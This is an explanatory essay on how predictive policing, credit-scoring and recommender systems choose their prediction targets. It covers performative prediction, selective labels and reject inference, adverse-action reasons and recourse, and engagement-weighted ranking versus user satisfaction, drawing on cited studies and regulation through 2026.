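The success rate was low partly because Geolitica made 80 forecasts a day, while residents and police reported about one crime a day of the relevant types. If each crime could match only one forecast, even perfect forecasts would have been correct about 1.4% of the time. The share of crimes anticipated, 10%, is therefore a fairer measure of the software's accuracy, though the success rate better reflects what officers would have experienced. Mohler and Porter warned that false positives can make officers less willing to use such forecasts.

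The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many officers there thought they could make similar predictions from experience. A forecast that officers think they could have made themselves is easy to accept and changes little, like the alert about Mr. C.

Forecasts also can't create a feedback loop if officers ignore them. An earlier investigation by The Markup looked at arrests in 11 police departments that used the software. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. The investigation also found that the software disproportionately sent officers to areas with more low-income, Black and Latino residents, but there is little evidence that the forecasts drove arrests.

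### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution *D* as past ones, whatever the model predicts. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use, *θ*, and is written *D*(*θ*). A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model.

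Two invented examples show how the direction of the influence matters. In the first, officers patrol a district heavily if the software predicts at least a 25% chance of finding a drug offence on a given shift, and lightly otherwise. They find one on 40% of shifts when they patrol heavily and on 10% when they patrol lightly. A prediction of 40% therefore leads to heavy patrols and a recorded rate of 40%, while a prediction of 10% leads to light patrols and a recorded rate of 10%. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, so they are stable and accurate even though the number of people using drugs is the same in both cases.

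In a hospital, successful treatment can have the opposite effect, which is why the CHARTwatch team was wary of retraining. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain condition get worse without treatment and 10% get worse with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 25%. A model trained on untreated patients predicts a 40% risk, so doctors treat everyone with the condition and only 10% get worse. After the hospital retrains the model on those records, it predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating and 40% get worse again. Any prediction here is self-defeating, because it leads doctors to the choice that makes it wrong.

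Medicine has self-fulfilling predictions too. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death makes the model look right.

The direction also varies within policing. When a patrol deters a burglar, no victim files a report, so a correct forecast looks like a false alarm. Mohler and colleagues looked for this effect in Los Angeles's Southwest division. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers had the analysts' map and 3.9% on days when they had the algorithm's. Deterrence would produce such a drop, but the counts were only 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Patrols might also make residents more likely to report crimes, which would raise the second figure.

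A police force can't judge its software by accuracy alone, because accuracy could rise when officers discover more minor offences where the software sends them and fall when they prevent burglaries there. To detect these effects, the force needs to count discovered and reported crimes separately, record where officers went, and withhold some forecasts from patrols at random for comparison.

### What the law allows in 2026

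The EU has the clearest legal limit. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so European police can still use maps like those in Los Angeles, and the law does little about feedback from patrol records.

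The UK has no equivalent ban. General equality and data protection law applies to predictive tools as it does to other police work. In August 2025, the government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales to help police predict where crime will happen, and said it aimed to have the map fully operational by 2030.

In the United States, no federal law bans predictive policing, and the rules depend mostly on states and cities. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned the practice in 2020, and Oakland followed soon after. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

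Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. By then, Geolitica had been shifting from forecasts towards general tools for managing patrols. One of its packages let a department choose its own locations and see how often officers had visited them, without an automated forecast.

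## Credit scoring, missing outcomes and reasons for refusal

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, whereas a patrol that finds nothing still leaves a record of the visit. US lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons, which puts pressure on lenders' choice of inputs and models.

A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's financial records to estimate the risk that they won't repay. It flags applicants whose predicted risk is high, and lenders usually refuse them loans.

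### From "will they repay?" to a label

A lender has to decide how many missed payments count as a default and over what period to count them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. It counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, used one dataset that recorded whether people defaulted on their next credit card payment and another that recorded whether they got into financial distress within two years.

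A short window gives lenders labels sooner, whereas with a two-year window, the newest loans they can learn from are already two years old, and the economy may have changed since. But a short window misses borrowers who have trouble repaying later. Monedo's label also counts a borrower who missed three payments and then repaid everything with interest as a failure, and one who kept up payments by borrowing elsewhere as a success.

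### Default, profit and the borrower's interest

Suppose a lender can make one more £300 loan and has three applicants. Mr. L has a 5% chance of default and would repay within a month, earning the lender £15. Ms. M has irregular wages and a 30% chance of default, but she would probably keep borrowing for two years, so the lender's expected profit is £200. Mr. N has a 15% chance of default, and the lender's expected profit is £40. A model that predicts default ranks Mr. L first, and one that predicts profit ranks Ms. M first. The loan would probably do the most good for Mr. N, who would use it to repair the van he needs for work.

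*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap between the first two targets at a British lender. Its loans averaged just under £300, with annual interest rates of around 600%. Loan examiners decided whom to approve. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The bonuses didn't depend on whether borrowers topped up their loans over the next year or two, although most of the lender's profit did.

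The lender assigned first-time applicants to examiners by rotation, so chance decided who got a lenient examiner and who got a strict one. This let the researchers estimate the profit from borderline applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. Borderline immigrants brought in £570 more profit than borderline applicants born in the UK, and borderline older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones. Early defaults did not differ significantly between the groups. The examiners were therefore treating these groups alike on early defaults, which determined their pay, and turning away profitable customers as a result.

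The researchers also started with the applicants whom the most lenient examiners had approved and tested different ways of refusing more of them. The table shows the effect of raising the refusal rate by 8.5 percentage points. Each column's models predict the outcome in that column.

| Who or what chooses the extra refusals | Change in default rate | Change in long-run profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
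| Stricter examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Model with all inputs | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Ordinary credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The stricter examiners reduced defaults but lost the lender money. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender would earn 21% more per applicant if it based all its decisions on a model of long-run profit. That estimate assumes the model correctly predicts the profit from people who never took out a loan. Some of the gain may also come from replacing examiners with a model, since the model that predicted defaults also did better than they did.

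Basing examiners' bonuses on early default was practical because staff turnover was 62% over six months, so few examiners would have stayed long enough to collect a bonus based on two years of profit. But using this measure also changed who got loans.

This evidence concerns how one lender paid its staff, though, not how it chose a model's target. There is little evidence that convenience has changed the targets of lenders' models. CarCorp's return to using credit scores is one example, but CarCorp sold leads and didn't lend money.

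Even less is known about the third target, borrower benefit. Profit is a poor guide to borrowers' welfare when it comes from repeated borrowing at 600% interest, and Dobbie and colleagues say that the effects of high-cost credit on welfare are largely unknown. Ranking by profit would have helped more immigrants and older people get loans, but those loans may not have been good for them. None of the studies discussed here examines who would be approved under a model that predicts borrower benefit. To train one, a lender would have to estimate how each person would have fared without the loan.

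### How missing outcomes mislead a model

Whatever outcome the model predicts, the lender observes it only for applicants it approved. This is the selective labels problem again, and an invented example shows how large the error can be.

A lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them employees and half self-employed. Its staff approve all 500 employees, and 50 of them default. They approve only the 100 self-employed applicants who bring proof of large savings, and five of those default. Of the 400 self-employed applicants they refuse, 120 would have defaulted.

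Nobody enters the savings in the database, so a model trained on the approved loans learns that 10% of employees default and only 5% of self-employed people do. Of all 500 self-employed applicants, 125 would default, or 25%. If the lender lets the model decide, it may approve every self-employed applicant. It would then expect 25 defaults per 500 loans and get 125. Testing the model on past loans would not reveal the problem, because 5% of the approved self-employed borrowers did default.

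If staff had recorded the savings, the model could have learned that self-employed people with large savings are safe. It would still have no outcomes for those without savings, so it would have to extrapolate from other borrowers.

### Guessing the outcomes or paying to see them

Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data. The simplest method counts every refused applicant as a default. In the example, this would put the default rate of the self-employed at 405 out of 500, or 81%. Another method, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores, by an amount the lender chooses. If the lender guesses that refused self-employed applicants default twice as often as approved ones, the estimated rate for the whole group is 9%. To reach the true rate of 25%, the lender would have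 to guess that they default six times as often, and it couldn't work out that number from its data.

Researchers can rarely check such methods, because they have no outcomes for refused applicants either. But Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues trained some models on about 39,600 ordinary loans alone, and others on those loans plus about 18,000 refused applications with estimated outcomes. They then tested the models on the randomly approved loans.

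| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC on the random sample |
|---|---|
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 |
| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 |

The researchers developed the last method themselves. It labels only the refused applicants whose likely outcomes seem clearest, marks more of them as bad risks than good ones, retrains the model and repeats. This worked slightly better than ignoring refused applicants, while the crudest method made the results much worse.

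Missing outcomes caused more trouble in evaluating models than in training them. Tests on approved loans alone were too optimistic and typically misjudged the AUROC by about 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test. They drew a random provisional outcome for each, based on an existing score, and averaged over many draws. They estimate that better training would raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.1 percentage points, while using the better test to decide how many people to approve would raise it by up to 5.7 points.

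Neither technique fully solves the problem in the savings example, where staff acted on information that wasn't in the database. In simulations, an older statistical method that models the approval decision and the outcome together did better than self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of the model's decisions, but much worse when they overrode few. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its results may not apply to a bank whose staff often override the model.

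A lender can avoid guessing whether refused applicants would have defaulted by approving some of them at random. In the example, it could approve 40 of the 400 people it would otherwise refuse and expect about 12 defaults, which matches the true rate of 30%. With so few loans, though, the count could easily fall anywhere between 6 and 18.

These experiments also cost money. In Monedo's random sample, 66% of loans went bad, compared with 39% of its ordinary loans, or about 530 extra bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 with 17% interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes, each bad loan costs about $220, and the experiment cost roughly $117,000. Some borrowers also fell months behind on a loan they would otherwise not have had. A lender can reduce both its losses and borrowers' arrears by approving a random share of people just below its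 cut-off, but it then learns little about anyone further down.

### Thin credit files

Refused applicants sometimes have other debts that show how they handle credit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked whether Americans who had been refused a mortgage defaulted on another loan, such as a car loan. Among people who got mortgages, defaults on other loans were closely related to defaults on the mortgage. The method can't cover people with no other loans.

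Researchers linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property and demographic records and tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUROC was 7 to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Many of these applicants have thin files, meaning credit reports that cover few loans or few years.

A noisy score can lead a lender to refuse good applicants even if the score is right on average. Suppose two applicants have scores 20 points above average, and the lender approves anyone it estimates to be at least 10 points above average. For the applicant with a long file, the lender counts 80% of the difference and estimates 16 points. For the applicant with a thin file, it counts 40% and estimates 8, so it refuses the loan. If the cut-off were below average, the same caution would help weak applicants with thin files.

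Better modelling did little to close the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority applicants more weight and tried advanced machine learning with hundreds of inputs. Differences in the credit reports, such as the number of loans and the length of the credit history, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no record of default.

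In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve in the first place. The result comes from a simulation, which doesn't explain how to obtain the missing information. People who are refused loans also have fewer chances to build a credit history, so a thin file can lead to refusals that keep it thin, much as police records stay sparse where officers rarely patrol.

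### How a lender produces reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, the reasons must be specific and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". These explanations are meant to help expose discrimination and help people correct mistakes and improve their credit.

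Lenders usually generate the reasons automatically, as standard phrases called reason codes. With a points-based scorecard, the software compares the applicant's points on each input with a reference value and reports the largest shortfalls. The table shows an invented applicant, Mr. O.

| Input | Mr. O's points | Average for approved applicants | Shortfall from average | Maximum possible | Shortfall from maximum |
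|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 55 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

Mr. O's main problem is his short credit history if his score is compared with the average approved applicant's, and how much of his credit he uses if it is compared with the maximum. Both explanations are accurate, but of the two, he can change only his credit use this month.

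In more complex models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Lenders can use Shapley values, which average how much adding an input changes the score across every possible order of adding the inputs. These values also depend on the reference group. Reasons are easier to produce and defend when a model adds up separate effects, when each input has an obvious meaning, and when more missed payments can never improve a score. A lender may therefore drop a useful input because it would look strange in a refusal letter. This favors flags that are easy to justify, but it can also keep out inputs that predict well only by accident.

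It is hard to tell how much accuracy lenders lose by having to give reasons. When Ustun and colleagues made a credit model rely on fewer inputs, its error rate barely changed. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that compressing inputs into new, abstract ones makes models hard to explain, but in their test it also reduced the AUROC to 0.730, so avoiding it did not make predictions worse. At the British lender, leaving out nationality, age and gender made predictions slightly worse, but lenders leave those out because of discrimination law. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having to give reasons.

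### The rules in 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars about algorithms and refusal notices. Venable (2023) summarises the first as advising that the notice requirements apply equally to "black-box" models. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), the second told lenders not to pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately explain the refusal. Choosing the closest reason on the list is convenient, but it can lead an applicant to fix the wrong problem.

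The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it described guidance as generally non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. The withdrawal didn't repeal the underlying law or regulation, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But the CFPB also announced that it would reduce enforcement, which may weaken lenders' incentive to get those reasons right.

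Regulation B changed in July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the new rule as proposed, though most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of them to refusal notices. One is the position that the Act doesn't cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The other two concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

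The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people whose credit is assessed automatically can demand an intelligible explanation of how the lender or scoring company used their data, and that a formula is not enough. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation and human review of automated credit assessments. The AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

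### A better score or better repayment

An accurate reason may still leave an applicant with nothing to do. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs they can control. Their method looks for the cheapest such change. If *x* is a person's data, *f* the model and *a* a set of changes, it solves

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

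where *A*(*x*) contains only feasible changes. People can't get younger, for example, or hold half a credit card. For a linear model, the method either finds the cheapest change or proves that there is none.

Suppose a score equals the number of on-time monthly payments in the past year, minus 5 if the applicant has ever defaulted, and approval requires 8 points. Ms. P has six on-time payments and defaulted ten years ago, so she scores 1. Even a perfect year would bring her only to 7, so she can never get a loan. If the model counted only defaults in the past five years, she would score 6 and need two more on-time payments.

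Simpler models may make the reasons for a refusal easier to state, but Ustun and colleagues found that they made refusals harder to reverse in a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. As the researchers simplified the model, some people lost any route to approval because of an input recording whether they had ever defaulted. Among those who still had a route, the median person had to move at least one input by 39 percentiles instead of 20.

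Missing data can have a similar effect. Using the other dataset, the researchers trained one model on everyone and another only on people aged 35 or over. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

A change that wins approval doesn't necessarily make someone more likely to repay. For one refused customer, the method found that raising her latest card payment from $0 to $790 would be enough. If she cut her spending to make the payment, her debt would fall and she would probably be a safer borrower. Borrowing the $790 from her brother would improve her score just as much but leave her total debt unchanged. For a 28-year-old, the suggested changes included an additional payment 60 to 89 days late. This probably happened because several measures of lateness overlap, and a rule that late payments can never raise a score would prevent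 it.

If many applicants learn to improve their scores without improving their finances, the inputs they change will predict repayment less well. Lenders can prevent some of this by using inputs that nobody can change, but such inputs leave people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues suggest comparing the easiest way to get approved by changing only inputs that affect repayment, such as income, with the easiest way when applicants can also change inputs open to manipulation, such as social media presence. If the second is much easier, applicants have an incentive to game the model.

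The comparison depends on knowing which inputs affect repayment, and lenders can't learn this from default records alone. Ustun and colleagues tested models on existing data and did not follow people who made the suggested changes. A lender could give all refused applicants the usual reasons and give a randomly chosen group a list of suggested changes as well. It could then compare how many in each group later qualify and how many of those repay.

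## Recommender systems and signals that arrive quickly

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, learn mostly from quick responses such as clicks. A social media company learns within seconds whether someone has clicked on a post, while a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays. But the company rarely finds out whether the person was glad to have seen the post.

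A flag here is a post that the system selects for someone's feed and shows automatically, without needing staff to accept it. But the company may rely on convenient signals to learn what to show. Clicks, replies and watch time (engagement) are plentiful, immediate and easy to compare in an experiment. Regret about a wasted evening comes later, and usually nobody records it.

### A weighted sum of predictions

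A company may want to keep its users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that such a broad goal can't determine which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Most large platforms therefore predict how likely the person is to respond to each post in various ways, multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

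score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(retweet) + *w*₃ × P(reply) + …

Twitter, now X, published the weights in its recommendation algorithm in March 2023. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75.

Suppose a like is worth 0.5 points, a retweet 1 and a reply 27. If someone has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195. If the same person has a 2% chance of liking an insulting post about a politician, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 2% chance of replying, that post scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56 and ranks well above the photo.

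The formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* considers this good for users because they can improve their feeds by rejecting what they don't want. It adds that platforms often change their weights, and Twitter soon updated the ones it had published. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released new ranking code in January 2026. According to X, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement, but a model based on Grok now makes the predictions.

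Quick signals also influence which version of the formula a company keeps. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. It reports that companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment, using measures such as clicks. Many also keep a holdout group, whose members don't get the new features, and compare it with everyone else after 6 to 12 months. A series of launches that each look good for two weeks could gradually move the system away from its stated goal, and a holdout group is one way to detect this.

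### When more watching means less value

Engagement can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

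In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four main quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self.
- *W* is what the person could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
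- *p* is the chance that a video pulls the person straight into the next one.

The expected number of videos watched, *T*, and their expected net value, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the person wants and the second covers those they watch after they have had enough. If *S* would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

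The table shows what happens to an invented user, Ms. Q (*v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9), as the company makes its videos harder to stop watching but no better.

| Pull of each video (*p*) | Videos watched per visit | Net value to Ms. Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | About 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

The company sees her watch more and more until she suddenly quits. If it had kept *p* at 0 and offered videos that held her reflective interest for longer, she might also have watched 14 videos per visit, but their net value would have been 7. The company can't tell these two cases apart by the length of her visits.

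A stronger pull isn't always bad, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a video is 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The net value to Ms. Q then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* increases from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero when *p* is about 0.9 and she watches nearly 19 videos per visit. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only while *p* is below 0.5.

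Many companies care more about retention, or whether people keep coming back, than about how long each visit lasts. In the model, retention shows that a user gets some value from the app, but not how much. Ms. Q still returns when *p* is 0.8, although she has lost four-fifths of the original value. Among many users who value their time differently, some would leave earlier, so a fall in retention would give the company some warning.

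Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate *p* for any real platform. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's true ones, which is reasonable for scrolling that people regret but may undervalue idle fun.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week.

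A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. To compare these with a chronological feed, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

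The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
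| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had selected, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that measured only time would have missed this difference.

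The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people more of what they already agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile, they got much less hostile content without this side effect.

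That third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured people's reactions right after each tweet, so it can't show whether any change in their feelings about the other side lasted.

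Some kinds of engagement match people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, asked 715 American users of X about values such as caring and tradition and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. On average, people's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

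Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People sometimes reply because they object to a post, and a formula that weights replies heavily will then show them more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs testing. Their data on participants' own responses covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

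### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

For years, Facebook had favoured posts that it expected people to like or comment on. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and the media. Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being (GBH, *Facebook Rolls Out New Plan for News Feed*, 2018).

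The changes reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, according to Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018). Facebook accepted this drop in one of its most convenient measures, although Zuckerberg expected the changes to make the company more successful in the long term.

The system still needed something it could predict for each post. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, wrote that the high weight on replies in Twitter's formula was very similar to Facebook's measure of meaningful interactions. But a high chance that someone will comment doesn't show whether the comment will be friendly or insulting.

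Cunningham and colleagues describe internal documents that show how Facebook evaluated the change. In one comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% relative to a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Leaked company analyses had found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be low quality.

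Predicted comments were only a stand-in for meaningful contact, so this was the same kind of target mismatch as with medical costs. Facebook eventually corrected part of the mismatch, for the topic where the harm seemed greatest.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to increase views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks. In 2012, it began to favour videos that people watched over those they "click on and then abandon", in the words of YouTube's post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Clicks fell at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term. Watch time revealed misleading titles better than clicks did, and it was nearly as quick and plentiful. YouTube also had a commercial motive. The same post noted that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", since the average household watched several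 hours of television a day.

Watch time doesn't measure whether someone regrets watching. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019, YouTube had two new internal measures: total time on the site and "quality watch time".

YouTube now lists two goals for its recommendations: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* includes an example from the director, Beaupré, of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. YouTube uses surveys to distinguish satisfaction from time spent.

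YouTube says each change brought the target closer to what viewers value, which would be the opposite of objective drift. But these public statements don't include the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a survey answer counts relative to another minute of watching.

### What short experiments miss

Engagement ranking seems to give people something they want. In 2020 experiments, moving people to a largely chronological feed reduced the time they spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. One reason is that the normal rankings used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so replacing them removed some protection against those sources.

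A quality signal is a score for the post itself, such as how likely it is to be clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues found broad agreement among workshop participants that many such signals increase long-term retention. The clearest public evidence comes from two long experiments:

- Facebook removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group. After a month, these people viewed about 0.4% more posts than others. After two years, they were less active.
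- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

The worse ranking would probably have scored higher in a two-week test in both cases. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to wait for slower signals, even if they care only about keeping their users. But much of this evidence comes from leaked documents and employees' accounts, and higher retention doesn't prove that users are better off.

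Broad outcomes such as well-being are harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, and about 157,000 to have the same chance of detecting a change of 0.01. A small platform can easily count clicks but may never be able to tell whether a new ranking makes its users slightly happier.

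### Asking users, and choosing the question

Surveys about individual posts are a compromise, because people answer immediately but have to stop and think. Few people see one, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One company told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. In the normal model used earlier for convenience and benefit, selecting posts by such a score alone would achieve about a fifth of the possible gain.

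Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often seen quite different answers when a survey asked whether a post angered the reader than when it asked whether the post would anger people in general. Most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube once offered options that went up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a decision it already wants to make.

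In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using such surveys in ranking improves retention, although several platforms had told them it did. Meta has since published some evidence. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a short video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

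Meta then tested the model in the live ranking with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. It doesn't report whether people were happier with the time they spent.

Other Meta researchers, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, chose their survey question for its link to retention. *Retentive Relevance* compared three questions on a large social media platform: whether a video was worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Only the third improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86. Using it in ranking for 14 days increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

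The drop in negative responses suggests that users gained something too. But the "worth your time" question is closer to what a user might mean by satisfaction, and a company that picks questions by how well they predict return visits would reject it. The survey then becomes another forecast of use rather than an independent check on it. In Kleinberg's model, a plan to return comes from the reflective self, so it is still a better sign than a long visit. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any effect on users' long-term value.

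### Changing the feed from outside

Researchers can also test rankings that no company has chosen to use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans saw either one of these or their normal feeds. Some of the alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

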